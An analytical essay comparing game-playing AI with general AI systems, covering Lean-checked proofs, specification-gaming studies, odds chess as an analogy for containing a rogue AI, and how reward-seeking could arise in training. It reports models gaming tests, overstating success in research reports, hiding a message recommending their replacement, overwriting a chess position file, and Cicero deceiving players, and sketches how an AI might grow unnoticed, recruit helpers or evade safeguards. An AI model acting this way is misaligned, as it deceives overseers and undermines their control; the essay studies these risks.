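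Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, illustrates the change. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version that Lean had checked in full. Dozens of copies of its model Claude had written the 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it checks out. Buzzard adds that the proof contains essentially nothing new about Fermat's theorem, because it follows the early literature. The proof is evidence of how much mathematics an AI can now put into checkable form.

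Dividing a long proof into smaller theorems can also provide results sooner. The complete proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents kept a map of how these depended on one another, and Lean could check each proof separately, so an agent could find out whether its own piece was right before the whole proof was finished. In this case, formal mathematics gives a learner earlier feedback than chess, where a program gets its result only at the end of the game.

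AI has settled open problems in the same way. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude for months, is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the logic. One of those checkers got through the full proof in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

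Even this signal has to be interpreted carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been found to contain a sign error, and OpenAI no longer vouches for them. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 papers, out of 290 with code, whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

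The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in how Lean cut up pieces of text. Two parts of the program gave different answers for the same piece, and the resulting contradiction could be used to prove anything, including Fermat's theorem. The fake proof was detectable because it listed an extra assumption, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike in such discoveries this year as AI became good at finding bugs. Breitner had not seen an AI exploit one unless somebody asked it to, and responded by building a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The remaining gap between what Lean accepts and what is true is small, and people know how to narrow it. The gap between proving a theorem and understanding it is larger, because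 a checker can certify a proof that no human can follow.

Code with tests is further from chess. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two AI models that METR assigned at random. The result is the script's running time, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older one, Opus 4.6, reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This result is clear, but it measures progress on one script rather than the progress in research that a laboratory wants.

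### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Its calculations have definite answers, but usually no program can check the reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems that a leading expert could typically solve in a day or less. To allow automatic grading, the questions include specific values that turn each formula into a number too awkward to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search, it got 46.

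At first Astra seemed to have done worse. When the graders took its apparent errors back to the experts, subtle mistakes turned up in several of the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The result of a chess game doesn't depend on how well the referee plays. But training Astra on the original answer key would have penalised it for correct answers. As models overtake the people who write the answer keys, mistakes in the keys will account for a larger share of the models' apparent errors. In physics, experts can still settle such a dispute by redoing the calculation, but where they can't, it may be impossible to tell a superhuman answer from a mistake.

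The test also covers only one part of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues chose problems with verifiable answers, and they point out that such problems appear late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. In their experience, agents free to choose their own problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and don't switch well to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues can't quantify this and say that others may have had different experiences. But they note that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. We would expect this difference if agents' progress depends heavily on having a checkable result.

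In laboratory science, the result comes from nature, and repeating the experiment resolves many disagreements. When Edison tested 1,600 filament materials, each test had a clear result because the lamp either kept burning or didn't. But in drug research, a test can show within days that a molecule binds to a protein, while the goal is to make patients better, and many molecules that pass the quick test fail the slower trials in patients. A faster AI can therefore propose far more candidates, but finding out which of them work still takes almost as long.

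### Research without a score for every step

AI research is hard to score, even though a better training method produces a model with better test results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows why. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. It compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

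Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after correcting for the fact that it made training much slower. Without that correction, the figure is 35%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models' reports suggested that they had succeeded. The reports described mechanisms that did little and barely mentioned the existing work the models had drawn on.

They had also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). This is tempting because it can make even a useless method look good. If such a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A chess programmer can make the same mistake by testing ten useless changes and keeping the highest scorer, but can then play another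 4,800 games, after which the advantage disappears. When each run takes hours of expensive computing, few people can afford to repeat the test that often, and an inflated result can go uncorrected for a long time.

Anthropic describes the model that wrote the Fermat proof as comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which allows a rough comparison. Epoch also tried Fable 5.1 on its task, although the model had probably seen the human paper during training. It began to implement the paper's method but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Models of similar ability thus did extremely well when Lean could check every step and poorly when their only feedback came from noisy training runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker, because the agents working on Fermat also had a published proof to follow and produced about six billion tokens, or word fragments, of output.

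*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses another study, which used no score. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, research normally depends on this kind of verdict, in which someone with experience decides whether the work is any good.

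Policy is the hardest case because people often disagree about what they want. One voter may think lower prices were worth the lost jobs, while another doesn't. Forecasting tournaments partly replace the clear result that a game provides, since everyone can agree afterwards on who won an election, and AI has roughly caught up with the best humans in these tournaments. But they score predictions of what will happen, and a government also needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

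### How optimising a proxy goes wrong

In most fields, people can't wait for the true result, so they train and judge AI systems on quicker proxies, such as tests, ratings or evaluations by another model. These often work well at first but can later fail.

Suppose a worker has ten hours to spend. An hour of real work adds one point to the worker's score and one unit of value for the employer, while an hour of tricks adds three points and no value. As long as the worker doesn't know the tricks, all ten hours go into real work, and the score and the value are both 10. Once the worker discovers them, spending all ten hours on tricks gives the best score, which raises the score to 30 and cuts the value to zero. Until then, the employer's records would have shown a perfect match between score and value. A more capable worker is more likely to find the tricks, so a proxy that was safe for a weak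 system may not be safe for a strong one.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is an early case from outside games. Its objective was to engage people. Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that Tay learned that racist insults did this best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Tay's objective was simple to write down, but the same article suggests that a self-driving car would need something like a carefully worded wish to a genie, covering prompt delivery, the law and the value of human life in uncertain situations. If the designers leave something out, the car can score well without doing what they intended.

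Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on the stated measure by means its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings to measure how often language models do this. In one, a model has to complete several data-entry tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. A script will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. The model games the specification if it invents an answer instead of reporting the problem. In two other settings, the model writes code that must pass a set of tests, including one that requires a wrong output. In a sales task, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

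Some of the study's settings use a comparison to rule out innocent explanations. In one, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the study measures how much more often the model leaves out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one. In another, an email assistant sees a message recommending that its user replace the assistant, and the study compares how often the assistant hides that message with how often it hides a similar one about a different product.

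Every frontier model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the study's finding about training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it with further reasoning training. In this training, a model works through problems step by step and gets a reward when its answer passes a check. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier level. The 32% rise came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning, and the next smallest rise was 56%.

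Some of this rise comes from greater competence, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat at it. Competence can't easily explain the whole pattern, since the rate also rose by an average of 43% in the tasks without code, though it rose much more, by 301%, in the coding tasks. Much of the training had used mathematics and code, the fields whose results most resemble those of games. Checks that are easy enough to run and clear enough to train on can therefore still encourage bad habits if they don't quite match the goal, even if the only flaw is one faulty test in a test suite.

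The study also tried two remedies. Giving models a way out, such as permission to skip an impossible task, cut gaming in the data-entry setting to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. This worked less well for the faulty coding tests. Telling models not to use a particular trick reduced the rate for all but one model, whose rate was already low, and nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task. Explicit instructions would probably help less in practice, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit, because the person writing them has to know the trick in advance. Some models may go further and make pleasing the grader their goal, which raises a question about their honesty as well as their skill.

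### Is reward enough?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, draws a much more optimistic lesson from it. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising a reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities that people associate with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel whose only goal is to get food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb and deal with other squirrels to do this well, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. Likewise, AlphaZero's designers rewarded it only for winning, and it learned openings, tactics and endgames because winning requires them.

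Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI trained on human writing is running out of new things to learn from people, and that future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate and hours of sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a tutor. The user could say when the outcome was unsatisfactory, and the system would adjust which measurements counted.

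Some replies concern whether a single number can express what people want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney, Precup, Singh and colleagues proved that the simplest kind of reward, which depends only on the present situation and action, can't express some tasks. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and its owner wants it to turn the same way both times but doesn't care which. If left-left and right-right both earn the maximum total, M, they add up to 2M. Left-right and right-left together involve the same four rewards, so they also add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so both must earn exactly M, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. The owner can fix this by letting the reward depend on the robot's earlier turn, so the proof shows a limit on simple rewards but doesn't refute Silver's hypothesis.

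Winning is the only goal in chess, so a chess program has nothing to trade against it. For systems with several goals, such as speed and safety, Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) for keeping a separate score for each. A system that adds the scores into one number may accept a little more danger for a lot more speed. With separate scores, the system's overseers can insist on a minimum level of safety and can change their priorities later without retraining it from scratch.

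Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objects to Silver and Sutton's 2025 programme in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He worries that a capable system might succeed in maximising its reward. If the reward depends on the user's reported satisfaction, the system can raise it by serving the user well or by manipulating what the user reports. The programme's adjustable rewards help with mistakes that the user notices and can still correct, but they help much less if the system has learned to prevent complaints.

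I find the original hypothesis plausible as a claim about ability. Evolution produced human intelligence with only survival and reproduction as its signal, although it needed an enormous number of lives to do so. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, which matters when results are slow to arrive. A reward that arrives once every ten years may be enough in principle but useless to a company that wants a product within a year. Heart rate can be measured every second, but a drug can lower it without making anyone healthier.

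But a general AI may not need a good reward in every field if what it learns in one carries over to others. People, for example, learn most of their judgement about policy from things other than running countries. The specification-gaming study suggests that training carries over, at least for bad habits, since models that had practised largely on mathematics and code also gamed tasks without code more. Useful skills still transfer incompletely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

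## What does a game leave out that the world contains?

Exact rules and an undisputed result both depend on the game having a boundary. Nothing outside the 64 squares can change who wins at chess, so a program can ignore everything else without playing worse.

A closed world such as chess meets three conditions. First, its state description, s, is complete, so two situations with the same description always have the same possible futures. A photograph of a chessboard is an incomplete description because it can't show whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle. Second, the list of legal actions, A(s), is complete, so players can't do anything that isn't on it. Third, an action a changes s into a new state T(s, a) and has no other effect, and nothing outside the game can change s.

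Even in chess, organisers have to step in to keep accidents from deciding games, and nobody does this for a general whose radio fails. In November 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem played over the internet against Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which started without some of its pieces to give them a head start. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), one player entered the wrong move just as he was about to force a draw, and another game stopped when a computer crashed. The organisers scored both as draws. Under the cash prize rules in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), anyone suspected of using another engine gets nothing, and a win against a crashed computer doesn't count.

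### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and illustrated it with an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With three actions and two possible states of the egg, the cook can list all six outcomes. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth one point, a rotten egg in the bowl ruins the omelette, and washing the saucer subtracts c points. If the egg is rotten with probability p, breaking it into the bowl has an expected value of 6(1 − p) and using the saucer has an expected value of 6(1 − p) + 5p − c, so the saucer is better whenever 5p is more than c.

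Savage called a setting like this a small world, where people can follow the proverb "look before you leap" and consider every possibility before acting. In what later writers call a large world, nobody can list every possibility in advance, so people have to leave some decisions until they arise.

The difference between a game and the world has little to do with size in the ordinary sense. Chess has something like 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and Savage mentioned it as a case in which nobody could do the full calculation. But the rules generate all of those positions, so an engine's only problem is that it can't examine them all, and a faster computer eases that problem.

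A restaurant owner planning for 2020 in the autumn of 2019 could have listed good weeks and bad weeks, a rent increase, and perhaps a fire, and might have estimated their probabilities well. But hardly anybody would have listed an order to close every restaurant in the country, and thinking faster about the listed items would not have added it.

An incomplete list also gets in the way of learning. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e is

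P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

A planner who leaves a possibility off the list of what could happen in effect gives it a probability of zero, and then no evidence can raise it. The planner could reserve 5% for "something else", but would still have no way to work out which action is best in that case.

This limit applies to fixed lists of possibilities, and it is weaker for a mind that can add to its list. People do so all the time, and language models can also describe possibilities that nobody has asked them about. A general AI might well think of more possibilities than any human planner. But its list, unlike a game engine's, would not be guaranteed to be complete, so it could never be certain that a plan covers every reply.

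### An agent inside its own world

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. His only connection to the game is through the screen he sees and the buttons he presses, so nothing in it can physically affect him. Emmy is part of the world she is reasoning about, so she has no screen or buttons. AlphaZero is in Alexei's position, while an AI agent that can run commands on a company's computers is much closer to Emmy's.

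Alexei can hold an exact model of his game in memory. A chess position takes only about 30 bytes to record, so even a phone can easily store the whole state. Emmy's world contains her own memory and a great deal besides. If her memory has n bits and the rest of the world has m bits, her memory can be in 2ⁿ states and the whole world in 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, so an average of 2ᵐ states of the whole world correspond to each state of her memory. She therefore has to plan with a simplified model, and its errors can build up over a long plan. She also has to model people who are trying to predict what she will do, so her model of the world has to include their models of her.

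Emmy can also alter herself. DeepMind's training software changed AlphaZero's parameters, but no move on the board could. Emmy might rewrite part of her program, start a copy or build a successor. She would want to know that the new version will still pursue her goal, even though it may be cleverer than she is. Demski and Garrabrant connect this problem with a result in mathematical logic: a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So Emmy can't settle the matter just by proving that the reasoning she and her successor would share never leads to a falsehood. Mathematicians manage without such a proof, and an AI might too, but a chess engine never faces the problem.

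Emmy can also alter the mechanism that scores her, whereas most specification gaming only exploits a badly chosen measure. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, asked language models to win at chess against a strong engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of them overwrote the file that stored the position, which put the engine in a losing position. AlphaZero had the same goal but could choose only from 4,672 moves, while the language models had no fixed list of actions.

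Being part of the world also makes Emmy vulnerable. No chess move can unplug an engine, but people can cut off Emmy's power, read her memory or restore an earlier copy of her. Whether her extra powers outweigh these dangers depends partly on what she and the people around her start with.

### Chess with unequal forces

Chess gives both players the same sixteen pieces, so an engine's victories are evidence only of its skill. An AI that came into conflict with people would probably start with far less than they have. It would have no factories or army, and it would run on somebody else's computers. The closest equivalent in chess is a game at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

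In 2023 an amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish 14 without its queen and lost only one game in ten. The amateur put the chance of winning a game with equal forces at less than one in a million. The method, according to *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, the human starts with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Once each side has lost its bishops and knights, worth 12 points, the count is 27 against 18, a 50% advantage. The essay concludes that no amount of intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance, and that people who discovered a rogue AI early might have an advantage that large.

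Stockfish was a poor choice for this test. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down, nearly every move appears to lose. It then picks the moves that lose most slowly against perfect play, which are often easy for a human to answer. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds bots, found a similar weakness in Leela. The bots played better against humans when they searched less, because searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless" (Kaufman, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Leela's ordinary network also struggled with positions unlike those in its training. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the network seemed to hallucinate bishops that were missing from the board.

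Leela's developers worked on both problems. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained the network further on games in which Leela started a knight down against an engine that imitates strong human play. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) changed the search. An ordinary search explores the opponent's replies by sending more and more simulations to whichever reply turns out best for the opponent. Joshi's version does this for a limited number of visits and then fixes the share of simulations that each reply receives.

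Suppose Leela's search is evaluating a trap, scored +1 if it works and −1 if it fails. In the first ten visits, the search tries the natural reply, which loses, seven times and the only good reply three times. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the good reply, so the trap's value drifts towards −1. The new search freezes the proportions at seven to three, so the value stays near 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and Leela may well set the trap. In Joshi's test at queen odds against a fixed opponent, increasing the ordinary search from 800 positions a move to 20,000 cut Leela's win rate from 35% to 25%. With the new search, the same increase raised it from 58% to 82%. Much of the apparent limit of skill therefore came from a wrong assumption about how the opponent would play.

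Results against people changed just as much. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary Leela network that started without a knight, and won six games, drew two and lost two. That December the American grandmaster Awonder Liang, who has almost the same rating, played the retrained network and won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, planned to play three fast games at knight odds but played sixteen, trying to get a second win. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, notes that Nakamura's score of 12.5% was much better than that of other elite players. Members of the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

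| Leela gives | Opponent | Time for the human | Games | Leela's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 16 | 88% | Kaufman |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 10 minutes + 3 seconds | 77 | 90% | Kaufman |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | First 7 of 8 | 43% | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 59 | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
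| Rook | 17 club and master players, average 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 31 | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second | 34 | 41% | Leela Chess Zero |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, after several other grandmasters had failed. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human given full queen odds must be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz.

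These results overturn the estimate that an amateur needs only an extra queen. By the end of 2024 the queen-odds bot was performing at a rating between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Even at the bottom of that range, an 1100 player would score about half a point in a hundred games, according to the Elo formula. The older rule of thumb that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points also overstates the effect of extra material. By that rule, starting without a queen instead of without a knight, a difference of six points of material, should lower an engine's rating by 1,200 Elo. Leela Chess Zero's results suggest about 70 Elo a point, which would make the drop about 420.

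Scott Alexander's figure of 2.4 pawns for the handicap an engine can give the best humans has held up better, at least for slow games. By Leela Chess Zero's estimates, a knight is worth about three pawns, and a player rated 2600 would break even in a long game if the engine started without a knight, so the best players should need a little less. The figure is too low for blitz, where Leela can give up a rook, worth about four pawns on the same scale, and still beat the world's top 50 players.

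Even with a long time limit, an extra rook is hard to use. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, the site that hosted the games, and some players lost with 90% or more. Weaker players also benefit less from a handicap. Kaufman once estimated that an extra knight is worth around a thousand Elo to an International Master but perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. Similarly, people who outnumber an AI a thousand to one would need to know how to use that advantage.

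Still, a large enough handicap beats skill in chess. Kaufman reports that Benjamin scored 94% in ten-minute games against the bot that plays without a queen. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had only ever played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess beat Leela, after about nine attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. That essay also explains why the online records may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or pick a harder setting, and many copy Leela's fast play and make mistakes.

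Odds chess partly supports both sides. Resources can defeat superior skill, but people can badly underestimate how many they need if they practice against a system that isn't trying to exploit their weaknesses. A laboratory could make the same mistake by testing its safeguards against an AI that makes no real effort to get around them. Such a test may reveal little about how strong the safeguards are.

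### When the weaker side can gain strength

A chess player who starts without a queen can get one back only by promoting a pawn, but in the wider world a side that starts with little can earn, borrow or steal more. Suppose an AI has a millionth of the resources of the people opposing it, and doubles its holdings every month while theirs stay the same. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, it draws level after 20 months. If it starts with a billionth instead, it needs 30 months, so a handicap a thousand times larger delays it by only ten months.

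But after three months the AI in this example has only eight millionths of what its opponents have. If they notice it then, and can find and stop it, they would face it with its original handicap almost intact. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI could grow for long without being noticed, and chess is no guide to that, because both players see every piece. The monthly doubling is also an assumption, and power stations and chip factories can't grow that fast, even if money can for a while.

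Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, and recruiting them can be quicker than building anything. When Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from peoples who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Smallpox and steel also helped him, so the conquest is poor evidence for the power of intelligence alone, but it shows how misleading a count of forces at the start can be. An AI could similarly recruit help by offering money, information or useful work to people who don't know what they are contributing to.

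Benjamin's games against Leela are the best evidence in chess that choosing the conditions of a contest matters. In ten-minute games at knight odds, he won one, drew 14 and lost 62. When he had about seven times as long to think, he was leading 4–3 with one game of the match to play. By the Elo formula, his results improved by about 420 points, as much as the difference for Leela between giving a knight and giving a queen. The exact figure means little, because seven games are very few and the developers changed Leela's settings during the match. But the Leela Chess Zero project also found that performance at rook odds differed by about 600 Elo between blitz and slow games. An AI that could force people to decide within minutes would gain a great deal without becoming more intelligent. People would gain as much from an arrangement that let them stop everything and think.

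People can use the openness of the world too. A government can bring in more investigators or cut the power to a data centre, whereas a chess player can't add pieces from outside the game or switch off the opponent. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* suggests that a weaker but more controllable AI might also help people defeat a stronger rogue one. The more intelligent side should often make better use of this openness, but people act first and own nearly everything at the start.

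People have another advantage that they lack in odds chess, because an AI trying to escape from a laboratory would get little practice at beating them. Leela's bots had played over a million games against humans by December 2025, and their developers regularly removed opening moves that did badly. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a passage on controlling powerful AIs, according to which human testers can learn from a failed attack and try again, whereas an AI caught in the attempt is probably much worse off. An AI could prepare by reading what people have written about their own mistakes, but it would not know which of them its guards are likely to repeat.

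The handicap may also shrink without any conflict. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that when an AI fails at a research problem, its developers will keep making it cleverer and giving it more tools, even as it looks increasingly able to escape. A chess player who is a queen ahead has no reason to give up that advantage, but a company that earns money from an AI has good reasons to give it more computers, access and authority, as do its competitors.

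## Does a game program ever have a reason to mislead the people who run it?

A company that gives an AI more authority relies on how the AI has behaved so far. That record is a good guide only if the AI would have behaved the same way with nobody watching. A chess engine such as AlphaZero always meets this condition because its input contains nothing about the programmers, so it can't play differently when they are watching.

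Training gave AlphaZero no reason to develop a habit of misleading the people who ran it, since no term in its loss depends on what a person thinks of a move. If an early version had happened to play in a way that made the engineers underestimate it, nothing would have strengthened that tendency, and training would have removed it if it led to losses.

The engine's evaluations are sincere in the same limited sense, because the number on the screen comes from the same calculation that guides the search. A program that exaggerated its chances to impress an audience would also misguide its own play. An evaluation can be badly wrong, but the error isn't an attempt to deceive anyone. Similarly, a move that no grandmaster can explain may be brilliant or a blunder, but the engine plays it only to try to win.

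### Bluffing and negotiating

Game programs do mislead their opponents. Leela sets traps for human players, and poker programs such as Libratus bluff. Bluffing follows from the arithmetic of the game. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program bets another 100 on the last round. Its opponent, whose hand can beat only a bluff, may fold or pay 100 to see the cards. Paying wins 200 chips if the program was bluffing and loses 100 if it wasn't. If a share x of the program's bets are bluffs, paying gains the opponent on average

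200x − 100(1 − x) = 300x − 100

This is zero when x is one third. If the program bluffed less often, the opponent could safely fold every time, and if it bluffed more often, the opponent could profit by always paying. A program that learns poker by self-play therefore tends towards bluffing on about a third of these bets. It needs no concept of honesty to learn this, and everyone at the table has agreed to a game that allows bluffing.

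Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a game in which it had to talk to its opponents. Seven players fight for control of Europe on a map set before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

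Cicero's planner predicted every player's moves and chose its own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta's researchers said that they had trained Cicero to be largely honest and that it never deliberately planned a betrayal while promising an alliance, although it could change its plan after sending a message. Peter Park, then at MIT, and colleagues examined the game records and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. In another, Cicero told a player who asked where it had been that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, when a fault had actually taken it offline for ten minutes.

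Cicero was evidently not reliably honest, but it wasn't especially good at deceit either. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and found that it won through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its mention of a girlfriend was probably an imitation of the excuses human players make, since the language model had learned from their messages.

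Any deception by Cicero or Libratus was directed at other players. Cicero's planner optimized for a good result in the game, and neither program had a model of the developers who would read the logs and decide what to do with it. A poker program can bluff its opponents and still give its owners an accurate record of every hand.

### How a general model comes to represent its overseer

Unlike a game program, a general language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, including research papers about testing AI, news reports about models that cheated, and discussions of how companies score answers. It can therefore learn what a safety test looks like the same way it learns what a chess opening looks like.

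The developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them. They give it many kinds of task, each scored by a grader, usually an automatic one. One grader may run tests on a program, another may compare a number with an answer key, and a third may be a language model that rates an essay. The tasks have little in common, but working out what the grader will reward helps in all of them.

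A model can earn high rewards without thinking about reward, as AlphaZero does. Whether training produces a model that does think about it depends on which habit earns reward sooner. To analyse this, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

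A simpler model in *Physics of RL* makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that in a given environment an AI thinks about the grader with probability p. It earns an average reward S when it does and L when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is then

pS + (1 − p)L

Training makes the program think about the grader more often as long as S, its success rate when it does so, is greater than L, its success rate when it relies on local skill. If p is how often it thinks about the grader, the push on this habit is proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L), and the push on the local skill is proportional to (1 − p)L(1 − L). For example, if p = 0.001, S = 0.6 and L = 0.4, the push is about 0.0002 on the habit and 0.24 on the local skill, which is 1,200 times as much. With a single environment, L overtakes S long before the habit has spread, and training then makes the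 habit less common.

If the same amount of training is divided among 1,200 environments and local skills don't carry over between them, each skill gets only 1/1,200 of the practice. If thinking about the grader carries over perfectly, it benefits from all of the training, so the pushes toward local skills and toward thinking about the grader start out equal. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer the habit of thinking about the grader was at the beginning, the more varied the training had to be before that habit won out. AlphaZero, by contrast, has only one game to learn and no way to think about a grader.

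The argument depends on thinking about the grader being useful across many tasks. Honest general skills such as arithmetic are also useful across many tasks, so varied training should favour them too. They may raise L everywhere until thinking about the grader offers no further gain. The model's author warns against taking its details too seriously. It shows how reward-seeking could spread, but experiments have to establish whether it does.

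### Whose wishes does the model follow?

The best experiment so far is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

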